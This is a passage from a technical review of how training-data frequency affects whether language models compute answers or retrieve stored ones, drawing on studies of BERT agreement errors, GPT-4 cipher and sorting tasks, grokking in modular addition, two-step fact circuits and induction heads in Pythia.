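| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence that error rates can fall with word frequency even when the model has no stored answers. Its subjects and verbs never shared a sentence in training, so BERT could not have memorized which went together. Its error rate still fell from 50.1% to 14.5% as the verbs became more common. Once a verb had occurred ten times, it made little difference whether BERT had seen it with that subject. The amount of training text hardly changed between settings, so a generally better model cannot explain the improvement.

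Noisy encoding would explain it if BERT often mistook a rare verb's form for singular when it was plural, or the reverse. Because each word has only two possible values here, the formula differs slightly from the one for multiplication:

accuracy = (1 − a) × (1 − b) + a × b

Here a and b are the probabilities of misclassifying the subject and the verb as singular or plural. The last term appears because two misclassifications cancel out. If BERT classifies a verb form no better than chance, b is 0.5 and accuracy is 50%, however accurately it classifies the subject. That matches its performance on unseen pairs when each verb form had occurred only once.

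To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. The first used BERT's activity at the gap to predict whether the hidden verb should be singular or plural. The second used BERT's representation of a given verb form to predict whether that form was singular or plural. The second probe made fewer errors on verbs that were more common in training, while the first was equally accurate on rare and common verbs. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. BERT seems to have applied the rule correctly, and most of its mistakes on rare verbs seem to have happened because it had not learned which form was singular and which was plural.

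In further experiments, Wei and colleagues held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. As the competing form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose frequency had not changed. This time the verb probe did not get worse. BERT's representation of the verb contained the information it needed, but BERT still predicted the more common form. Misreading therefore explains the effect of absolute frequency but not the effect of relative frequency.

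An output prior would produce this result. Wei and colleagues interpret it more cautiously, as closer to what they would expect from item-by-item learning. They could not tell whether BERT had the rule and the prior overrode it, or whether BERT had no rule for these verbs. The first explanation is more likely because BERT applied a rule to verbs with balanced forms. In either case, a preference for "long" over "longs" is a stored fact about one verb, not a stored answer for each sentence.

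A probe can show that a network's activity contains information, but not that the network uses it. The match between the probes' errors and BERT's is good evidence for misreading, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether correcting a misread verb inside the model improved its answer.

### Ciphers, sorting and counting

BERT is small by current standards, and agreement is a simple rule. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using eleven tasks. Most of these can be done with a short procedure that works equally well on any input. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" This version, rot-13, is often used on internet forums to hide spoilers.

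To test whether the probability of the answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode rot-13 versions of sentences from a news site, the same sentences with unlikely words substituted, and those altered sentences with their words scrambled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the scrambled ones. The coded messages were about equally improbable as text, so the difference came from the probability of the answers. When GPT-4 reversed the order of words in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was scrambled.

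The wrong answers provide stronger evidence than the accuracy figures. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "chanted" in place of "changed". Both models restored the plausible word more often than they decoded the actual one. For a coded sentence about people building a bridge "of their owl", GPT-4 produced "of their own". A model would have to decode most of the letters to make that mistake. McCoy and colleagues also note that this tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing error.

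GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and only 17% when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, although the longer list should be slightly harder to count. For lists of words, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with its size.

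The probability of the input mattered much less. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the published version of the study, and found that input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, a task that only retrieval can solve. The weak effect on other tasks is evidence against misreading as a major cause of errors in the letter and word tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could also spell more than 99% of the words in a separate test, so they had little trouble identifying the letters. The output prior explains those errors better.

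Neither mechanism explains the effect of task frequency so easily. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in text because people use them to explain ciphers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. The decoded sentences were the same for every shift, so the output prior cannot account for the difference. Nor is a shift of 2 harder to carry out than a shift of 3. Other tasks gave similar results:

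| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

The common calculation in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers serves as a control because ascending and descending order appear in text about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

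McCoy and colleagues attribute these gaps to noisier evidence, since a model that has seen few examples of a task estimates poorly how its inputs relate to its answers. That is reasonable in general, but a drop from 76% to 2% suggests something more specific. A model with one general procedure for shifting letters by any number should not do so well at 1 and 3 and so badly at 2. GPT-4 more likely learned a separate letter-by-letter mapping for each popular shift, because the relevant circuits formed only for some inputs. Such a mapping is still computation, but it does not extend to other shifts, so an evaluator who tested only rot-13 would overestimate how general the ability was.

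When GPT-4 had no working method, its answers bore little relation to the question. Asked to decode a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. Its answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Bayes' rule predicts this behaviour too. If the evidence favours no answer over any other, the output depends only on the prior, and well-known quotations are among the most probable sentences. These quotations are memorized text, so it would be misleading to describe them as the result of a noisy computation. The rot-13 errors are different, because most of each message was right.

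### Models that write out their reasoning

Most of the models in these tests answered immediately. Models that write out intermediate steps have more chances to check their work. Writing a step can also remove noise because, as Raju and Netrapalli point out, choosing a specific digit rounds away small internal errors that would otherwise carry over to the next step. Reasoning models should therefore have smaller gradients, unless the output prior also affects the text they write.

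In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests with o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 as its first model trained specifically to reason. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Accuracy was much higher than GPT-4's throughout, but the gap between common and rare answers was slightly larger in percentage points.

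The effect of task frequency shrank. On the original versions of the tasks, o1 did about equally well on common and rare variants, perhaps because of a ceiling effect. McCoy and colleagues then made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting required comparing later letters, o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12, but only when the hidden message was improbable.

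The model o1 scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also generally used more tokens when the right answer was improbable. Extra reasoning could therefore hide a difference in difficulty from anyone who measured only accuracy. However, three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in reasoning length, so longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of a rare task.

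McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could affect a reasoning model. It could bias each piece of text as the model writes it, an effect that a separate study of ciphers found in models that reason step by step. It could also bias the choice between several lines of reasoning, if the model treats a more familiar answer as more plausible. McCoy and colleagues could not determine which of these affected o1, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users.

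Later cipher tests have produced similar errors. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best score at a shift of 12 was 36% on natural text and 20% on random letters. In one example with a shift of 3, it decoded one meaningless word correctly but turned another into the English word "ranker" instead of "rakibo", which is the kind of error an output prior would cause in a mostly successful decoding.

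*CipherBank* (2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1 on messages that contained personal details. One wrong answer was a New York address at "123 Main St" with a 555 telephone number, while the actual message described a police sergeant, her patrol car and her equipment. The answer had the general form of a record but hardly any of the message's content, so it is more like GPT-4's Shakespeare quotation than a decoding slip. All the models had trouble with names. Both mechanisms could contribute, because many names are rare and hard to predict from the surrounding words.

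Ceiling effects make newer models harder to assess. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still failed on long enough problems in Raju and Netrapalli's experiments, but those experiments did not compare common content with rare content. White and Arase made that comparison for Gemma 4, a 2026 model, but only on grammar. A useful follow-up would vary both the length of a problem and the frequency of its contents.

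### Frequency effects in people

Psychologists and linguists have had the same problem interpreting how people use language. An English speaker can form "adds" from "add" by a rule, without having heard "adds" before. Yet in a 2015 review of how children learn language, Ben Ambridge and others described frequency effects as ubiquitous. Common forms reduce errors when they are correct, and cause errors when a rarer form is correct. Wei and colleagues borrowed both predictions for their study of BERT. They also cite the linguist Alec Marantz's view that frequency affects every level of language processing. If he is right, a speaker may handle a common regular form better because its parts are easier to recognize or combine, without having stored the whole word.

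Psychologists disagree about why adults take longer and make more errors on sums with larger numbers, even when all the numbers are single digits. They have generally explained this by how quickly people retrieve the answers from memory. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) asked whether researchers had been right to dismiss counting as an explanation. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) then argued that adults solve very small sums by counting so quickly and automatically that they mistake it for remembering.

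Other researchers have disputed this. One review concluded that the evidence did not justify abandoning the retrieval account, and a later study found that retrieval better fitted the pattern of response times in schoolchildren. How adults add 2 and 3 is therefore still an open question, even though psychologists can measure response times and ask people what they did. The dispute shows that a fast answer with no visible steps is weak evidence of retrieval, and that performance on easy and hard items may not distinguish retrieval from computation, though it does not show that language models compute.

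McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to frequency than language models are, because people can hold a procedure in mind and apply it deliberately to an unfamiliar case. They did not test people on the same tasks.

### Whether noise can excuse any failure

A sceptic can object that no result could count against the claim that a model computes its answers if right answers are credited to the algorithm and wrong ones are blamed on noise. Ku and colleagues note that cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on circumstances such as how a question is phrased. The distinction is legitimate, but it can protect any claim about ability if nobody says in advance which circumstances matter and how.

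The reply is that each source of noise predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Source | Where errors should be common | What wrong answers should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy encoding | Questions with a rare part, in every task that uses that part | The right answer to a slightly different question | Errors on inputs that the model has encoded correctly |
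| Unreliable steps | Long problems, with a smooth decline as length increases | Mostly correct, with a slip somewhere | Accuracy that rises and falls erratically with length |
| Output prior | Questions whose right answer is rarer than a similar wrong one | More common than the right answer, and close to it | Errors that favour rarer answers as often as common ones |

For example, a model that misreads 23 as 28 should output 504 for 23 × 18. It could also make that error by retrieving the answer to a neighbouring question. But if the model consistently misreads 23 as 28, it should also output 46 for 23 + 18. An error in one stored product would not affect addition.

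Some of these predictions have failed. When Wei and colleagues varied relative frequency, misreading did not explain BERT's errors. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected the model was switching between methods for different lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli tested that explanation by telling the model to split each number into digits and follow a prescribed procedure. They avoided the word "addition" so as not to trigger its usual methods. Accuracy then followed the formula. They also tried to reduce the noise by having Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place value. With the labels, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This improvement is more persuasive than a well-fitting curve, because a formula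 with two adjustable quantities can fit many smooth declines in accuracy.

The sceptic is right about some cases. GPT-4's 2% accuracy at a shift of 2 does not fit any row of the table, and the simpler explanation is that it had not learned that cipher. Anyone who attributes a model's failures to noise therefore has to name the source of the noise and predict what errors it should cause before looking at the wrong answers. If the errors do not match the prediction, the explanation fails for that class of questions, even if the model computes reliably on others.

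## How training data decide which circuits form, and for which inputs

Training frequency can affect whether a circuit forms and which inputs it handles, as GPT-4's failure on the cipher with a shift of 2 suggests. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on synthetic data, where researchers can control every example and inspect the network as it learns.

### Grokking in modular addition

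In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, and becomes accurate on those only much later in training. Alethea Power and others first reported this in small transformers that learned tasks such as modular arithmetic.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition. It had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 80 gives 27. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Accuracy quickly reached 100% on the training pairs but stayed low on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the network was nearly perfect on the unseen pairs too.

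Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle:

1. The embedding converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. If 113 steps make one full turn, 60 becomes 191° and 80 becomes 255°.
2. The middle of the network combines these values to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. It uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In the example, the sum is 446°, which is the same direction as 86°.
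3. For each possible answer, the output layers compute the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The cosine is largest when the two match, and 27 has an angle of 86°.

With only this slow rotation, neighbouring answers would be almost tied, with 27 scoring 1 and 28 scoring 0.998. The network instead used five faster rotations, at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic rate. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

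Accuracy fell to chance when the team removed the activity at these five rates, but performance improved slightly when they removed the activity at all other rates. The network therefore depended on the rotation algorithm and got no benefit from its other activity.

The circuit behind the sudden jump in accuracy grew gradually. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorized the training pairs. The rotation circuit then grew while the stored answers remained. Finally, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, removed the stored answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. For part of training, the network had both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, as in the mixed account. During that time, anyone judging the network by its low accuracy on new pairs would have wrongly concluded that it had learned no rule.

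*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for modular addition.

An orderly circuit can also look disorderly under the wrong analysis. Using a mathematical tool suited to multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks multiply by converting each number into an exponent and adding the exponents. For example, when only remainders after division by 7 are kept, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had thought that networks multiply by a less interpretable method than they add, because the rotations they found in multiplication used every available rate. The paper attributes that result to the use of a tool suited to addition.

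### Why a rule can displace stored answers

Why would a network that already gets every training example right go on to learn a rule? The explanation in Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, starts from the quantity that training tries to minimize:

loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the parameters)²

The second term is weight decay, and α sets its strength. Even when every answer is right, a network can reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay penalizes larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. When two circuits both fit the training data, training strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

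Their central claim is that memorizing circuits become less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing circuits do not. Suppose storing each answer takes one unit of resources and a rule takes 1,000 units in total. Storing the answers then takes fewer resources than the rule with 400 examples, but four times as many with 4,000. The two take equal resources at a critical dataset size, here 1,000 examples.

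Grokking also requires the network to learn the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where training could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When both circuits grew equally quickly, accuracy on new examples improved without a delay. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, it never took over.

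The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. When Varma and colleagues continued training a grokked network on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorizing and its accuracy on unseen examples collapsed. Networks trained on datasets near the critical size improved late and only partly, reaching 83% accuracy on unseen examples in one case. Later training on too few examples can therefore replace a generalizing circuit with a memorizing one.

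This theory also implies that repetition and variety affect learning differently. A new example increases the resources needed for memorization only if the network does not already answer it correctly. Another copy of "23 × 18 = 414" adds nothing to the resources needed to store that answer, while a new product such as 23 × 19 requires more. A high combination frequency can therefore make an answer easy to store without favoring learning multiplication, whereas a number's appearance in many different products does favor learning the rule.

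### A circuit for two-step facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to question answering than modular addition, which requires no knowledge of the world. The model must combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The paper calls the two original facts atomic facts, the conclusion an inferred fact, and Michelle the bridge entity.

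The team invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts, or 40,000 atomic facts in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all of these, along with a sample of the facts that could be inferred by combining them. They kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every training combination, so the model saw these facts only on their own. They then tested the model on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations, and separately on combinations of the facts it had seen only on their own.

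The model reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on the first test had never exceeded 9.2% by then, and became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on the second test was still zero after 2 million steps.

### How the team found the circuit

Wang and colleagues used two methods to trace how the model combined facts. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which token that state most resembles. In causal tracing, the team ran the model on one question, then on a version with one token changed so that the answer was different. They copied a single internal state from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed. They repeated this over 300 examples to measure how strongly each state influenced the output.

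The circuit they found has two stages:

- **The lower layers, from 0 to 5,** use "Barack" and "wife" to look up Michelle. By layer 5, the state at the position of "wife" represents Michelle. The model carries "born in" forward at its own position.
- **The upper layers, from 5 to 8,** use Michelle and "born in" to look up 1964, which becomes the output.

When the model had just fitted its training data, its layer-5 state already represented the bridge entity, so the first stage was present. But this state had little influence on the answer at first and gained influence during grokking. The model had probably been linking "Barack, wife, born in" directly to 1964, and gradually learned the second lookup. An evaluator who looked only for the bridge entity might have concluded too early that the model was reasoning in two steps.

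### What determined the speed of learning

The model generalized faster when training contained more inferred facts for each atomic fact. At a ratio of 7.2, it generalized only after the long delay described above. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Making the dataset larger at a fixed ratio did not change this pattern.

Wang and colleagues explain the result through circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of cost. A memorizing circuit has to store every atomic and inferred fact. A generalizing circuit has to store the atomic facts once in the lower layers and, at most, once more in the upper layers. For every 1,000 atomic facts, the numbers are:

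| Inferred facts per atomic fact | Stored by the memorizing circuit | Stored by the generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | up to 2,000 |
| 7.2 | 8,200 | up to 2,000 |
| 18 | 19,000 | up to 2,000 |

This result is compatible with the idea of a critical dataset size, although Wang and colleagues present it as a correction. Modular addition always uses the same 113 numbers, so every extra example raises the number of combinations per number. With invented facts, the team could add entities and combinations at the same rate. The number of different combinations that include each part during training seems to be what matters in both cases.

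### Facts that the circuit could not use

The model scored zero on the second test even though it answered correctly when asked about each fact individually. It also completed the first step, since its layer-5 state represented the right bridge entity. It failed because the upper layers needed their own copy of the second fact, and training had created no pressure to store one for a fact that had never been the second step of a combination.

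A circuit can therefore compute answers and still work only for inputs whose parts were trained in the right role. Two facts might appear equally often in the training text, but if only one of them appeared in two-step questions, the model could use that one in new combinations and not the other. Counting how often each fact appeared would not explain the resulting difference in accuracy. Someone who saw the model fail on new combinations of facts it knew might also conclude that it had memorized all its two-step answers, when it in fact had a working circuit that could use only some of those facts.

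This limit depends on the task. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities by an attribute such as age, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The model looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers, then compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. They also found that performance on the two-step task improved when layers shared parameters, which lets the upper layers use facts stored in the lower ones.

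In a harder version of the comparison task, the team removed the attribute values of some entities from training but kept comparisons between those entities and others. The model then compared pairs of these entities with 99.3% accuracy. The team examined the model and found that it had inferred most of the missing values during training and represented them like any other fact. A value that looks memorized may therefore never have appeared in the training text.

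### When grokking and the circuit come apart

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that grokking and a generalizing circuit do not always occur together, so a late jump in accuracy is not by itself good evidence of computation. The study used a similar set of 40,000 invented facts and the same 5% split, but its transformers shared parameters between layers and could therefore learn to combine the facts that had appeared only individually.

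In an ordinary run, the model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to find the right bridge entity for the new combinations. It then learned to use that entity to reach the answer, and accuracy stabilized after a million steps.

The team then added training questions that combined each held-out fact with an ordinary fact, with the held-out fact as the first step in some questions and the second step in others. Within 300,000 training steps, the model had formed the circuit without the long delay, and every correct answer to the test questions went through the bridge entity.

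When the team added only the questions that used these facts as a second step, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking. But the team could no longer find the right bridge entity in the middle layers with the logit lens, so the model seemed to be reaching its answers another way. The lens could miss an entity that the model represents in an unusual form, but this model also did worse at combining new facts with old ones, which supports the view that it lacked the usual circuit.

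He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking adds memorized facts to a reasoning path that already exists for other facts. If so, training could add facts to the same circuit at different times, depending on how often the training data combined them with other facts. Differences in reliability between frequent and rare facts would then reflect which facts had been added so far.

Once the circuit was mature, the team trained their models on 2,000 more facts and tested those facts in two-step questions. The models could often use a new fact as the first step straight away. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge entity but could not complete the step without further training on combinations that contained the new facts. These results apply only to transformers that share parameters, and the team tried only a few ways of adding data.

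### From invented facts to real ones

The pattern also holds on somewhat more realistic data. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts from a Wikipedia-based question set. The original data had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts, and the model did not grok. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, which raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for two-step questions.

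After this, the model correctly answered 96% of comparison questions about facts that it had never seen in a training comparison, compared with 59% for a model without the extra data. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether two places are in the same country, so 59% is not far above guessing. On two-step questions, the model scored 93% on new combinations of facts that it had seen in other combinations, but only 7% when the facts had never appeared in a combination. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between the two tasks. The facts were short triplets, so the test is still far from ordinary text. With full Wikipedia paragraphs, learning was slower and the gains were modest.

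Large language models also typically train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network went through its examples 40,000 times. A large model never comes close to fitting all of its training text perfectly, so it has no single point after which a delayed jump could occur. The competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits is more likely than the delay to carry over to large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a two-step route from Dallas to Austin, but the experiments that found it did not test whether the route works less well for facts that rarely appear as a second step.

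### Rare rules need more data

In these experiments, the researchers mostly gave each number or entity a similar amount of training, but in real text some appear much more often than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied the effect of this kind of imbalance in the rules of an artificial grammar. They generated strings from the grammar, in which each symbol expands into several simpler ones, and trained networks to identify the symbol at the top. The frequencies of the rules at one level of the grammar followed a power law, as word frequencies do.

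Their theory assumes that a network learns a rule once the rule's effect on the data stands out from chance variation. If f is how often the grammar uses a rule and P is the number of training examples, then:

- the strength of the rule's effect is proportional to f²
- the chance variation is proportional to f ÷ P

The two are equal when P is proportional to 1 ÷ f, so a rule that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many examples. In one of their settings, P is about 625 ÷ f, so a network would need about 6,250 examples to learn a rule used 10% of the time and 625,000 to learn one used 0.1% of the time. Learning the common rules does not help, because a network cannot deduce the rare ones from them.

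A network partway through training therefore knows the common rules and not the rare ones. In this model, it classifies an input correctly only if it knows the rule behind each part:

accuracy = (share of rule uses that the learned rules cover)^(number of parts)

If the learned rules cover 95% of uses, accuracy is 90% for inputs with two parts and 66% for inputs with eight. The network applies the rules it knows without error, so this frequency gradient does not require noisy encoding or an output prior.

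The theory closely matched the learning curves of small convolutional networks. In these curves, errors fall as the data grow, at a rate that depends on how uneven the rule frequencies are. Earlier theory had derived the same rate for a learner that only stores examples, so one cannot tell from the curve's shape alone whether a network is retrieving stored examples or computing answers.

The rule frequencies mattered less when transformers predicted the next symbol instead of identifying the top one. They still needed more data to learn rare rules, but their overall rate of improvement depended on the structure of the grammar.

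### Rare cases of a common task

A case can be rare even when all its parts are common. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to say which of two four-digit numbers is larger. When the numbers are drawn uniformly at random, the last digit decides the answer in only about 1 in 1,000 pairs, because the first three digits must match. Such data would give a model little training in comparing last digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a balanced dataset, with many more pairs that share their leading digits.

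One study found that the order in which a model learns parts of a task depends on the correlations in its data. Transformers trained to add four numbers below 1,000 learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order people use on paper. A single digit of one of the numbers is correlated with the leading digit of the answer, but not with the lower digits unless the model also takes carrying into account. When the researchers replaced the leading digit with a random one, the models failed to learn the lower digits. A model that gets large sums roughly right may therefore be partway through learning to add, rather than recalling similar sums.

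How much data a model needs to learn a rare case depends on what it can learn from related cases. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to sort points into classes, each of which contained several subclasses. When the subclasses of a class were no more alike than those of different classes, a network never learned a subclass missing from its training data, but adding a few examples was enough for it to generalize late in training. When the subclasses of a class resembled each other, a network could generalize to a missing one without any examples. Carvalho and colleagues argue that uneven sampling causes grokking. However, they also started their networks with unusually large parameters, which earlier researchers had linked to grokking, so sampling may not be the only cause.

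### When imbalance helps

Uneven data can also help a network learn a rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In some of the training data, a shortcut often gave the right answer, because the largest number was odd or even in the same way as the sum. They then tested the models only on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows how many of 30 training runs reached 100% on this test:

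| Training examples where the shortcut works | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

The one-layer model had one attention head, and the two-layer model had two per layer. The one-layer model got stuck relying on the shortcut, while the two-layer model did best when the shortcut was most common.

Chou and Hoang suggest that this happened because training adjusts a network in response to its errors. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples where it works have little further effect. In the 90% condition, the remaining examples then had about 9 to 17 times as much influence on the parameters, and a model with enough capacity could use them to learn the real rule. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Stronger weight decay also made most of the successful runs lose the rule. Imbalance here refers to how often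 the shortcut works, not how often a number appears. The results still show that a model can rely on a superficial pattern for common cases and learn a rule from the exceptions.

### Stored answers or answers from the context

A language model can also take an answer from its context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and contrast it with in-weights learning, in which the model stores an association in its parameters. For example, a model may have learned that "Turing" usually follows "Alan", but in an article about the mathematician Alan Baker, it should predict "Baker" from the earlier mentions instead. Induction heads are attention heads that do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it.

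A 2022 experiment by Stephanie Chan and others showed that the training data affect which of the two a model learns. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, summarize its results. The models learned to label images from a few labelled examples. Three properties of the data favoured in-context learning over stored labels:

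- burstiness, meaning that similar items appeared in clusters
- large differences between images of the same class
- labels that changed from one context to another

When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, the models instead became good at both. This result makes the mixed account more plausible for language models.

The diversity of tasks has a similar effect. In 2023, Allan Raventós and others trained transformers on regression problems, each presented through a few solved examples, and varied how many different problems the training data contained. When the data contained few problems, the models treated each new one as though it came from the training set. Above a certain number, they could solve new problems from the examples alone, because storing any particular problem was less useful when there were many.

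Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived a formula for this competition in a two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons. The model learned stored associations first, because they required only one change to its parameters, while an induction head required three coordinated ones. After that, the induction head could learn only from cases that the stored associations got wrong. Their share of the data is

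share = r + (1 − r) × v

where r is the proportion of rare tokens, for which the model has no stored association, and v is the proportion of common tokens that something unusual follows. If both are 10%, the induction head receives only 19% of the training signal that it would otherwise get. If both are 1%, it receives about 2%. Burstiness offsets this, because the signal grows in proportion to how many times the relevant pair appears in the context.

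The formula helps explain why Zipf's law might support both abilities. Common tokens appear often enough to make storing their associations worthwhile, and the many rare ones keep training the induction head. The formula also fits Chou and Hoang's explanation, since in both cases the more general circuit learns from examples that a simpler one gets wrong. But the theory depends on strong simplifications, such as the assumption that a model never sees the same rare token in two different texts.

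Aoyama and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on a billion tokens of English web pages, and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. Induction heads did not form when only 30% of passages contained one. Above that level, more repetition produced stronger heads. Heads also failed to form when the model could see no more than 16 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for repetition. In experiments with artificial text, heads formed when pairs repeated often and the first token of a pair reliably predicted the second.

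In larger models, Aoyama and colleagues tested when induction heads appear, but not how they depend on repetition. A formula based on the amount of text in each training step predicted the timing well for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

A token that is rare in the training data can still be repeated often within a single passage. A rare surname may appear in only one article but occur there 20 times, which gives the model many chances to learn to copy it. An induction head can therefore learn from rare tokens as well as common ones, though it may not copy both equally accurately.

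## A test case: copying random tokens

A model that correctly copies a sequence of random tokens cannot have stored that sequence, so it must be following some procedure. Yet language models copy common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Copying is therefore a clean test of whether higher accuracy on common inputs implies that a model is retrieving stored answers. Researchers have also traced the circuits that do the copying, and can compare those that handle common tokens with those that handle rare ones.

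### How induction works

Suppose a text contains the words "lamp river seven cloud", then ten unrelated words, then "lamp river seven" again. A model that detects the repetition should predict "cloud". Researchers call this kind of copying induction. Induction heads do it with the help of heads in earlier layers:

1. At every position, a previous-token head adds a record of the token just before it. The position of "cloud" therefore carries the information that "seven" came before.
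2. At the second "seven", an induction head attends to the earlier position whose record matches "seven", which is the position of "cloud".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "cloud" to the current position, which raises the probability of "cloud" as the next token.

These steps would work for any tokens. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others claimed that models continue such patterns "regardless of what A and B are", where A is the repeated token and B is the one that followed it. If that were exactly true, a model would copy tokens that were rare in training as reliably as common ones.

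Stored answers cannot explain success on this task. A list of 1,000 tokens can form about 10¹⁸ different six-token sequences. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training text could contain at most one in three million of these sequences.

### A gradient without stored answers

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested copying in ten Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a random prefix, a target token, a random gap and then the same prefix again. A model passed if the target was its most probable next token. With a gap of ten tokens, accuracy depended on the length of the prefix:

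| Model | 1-token prefix | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
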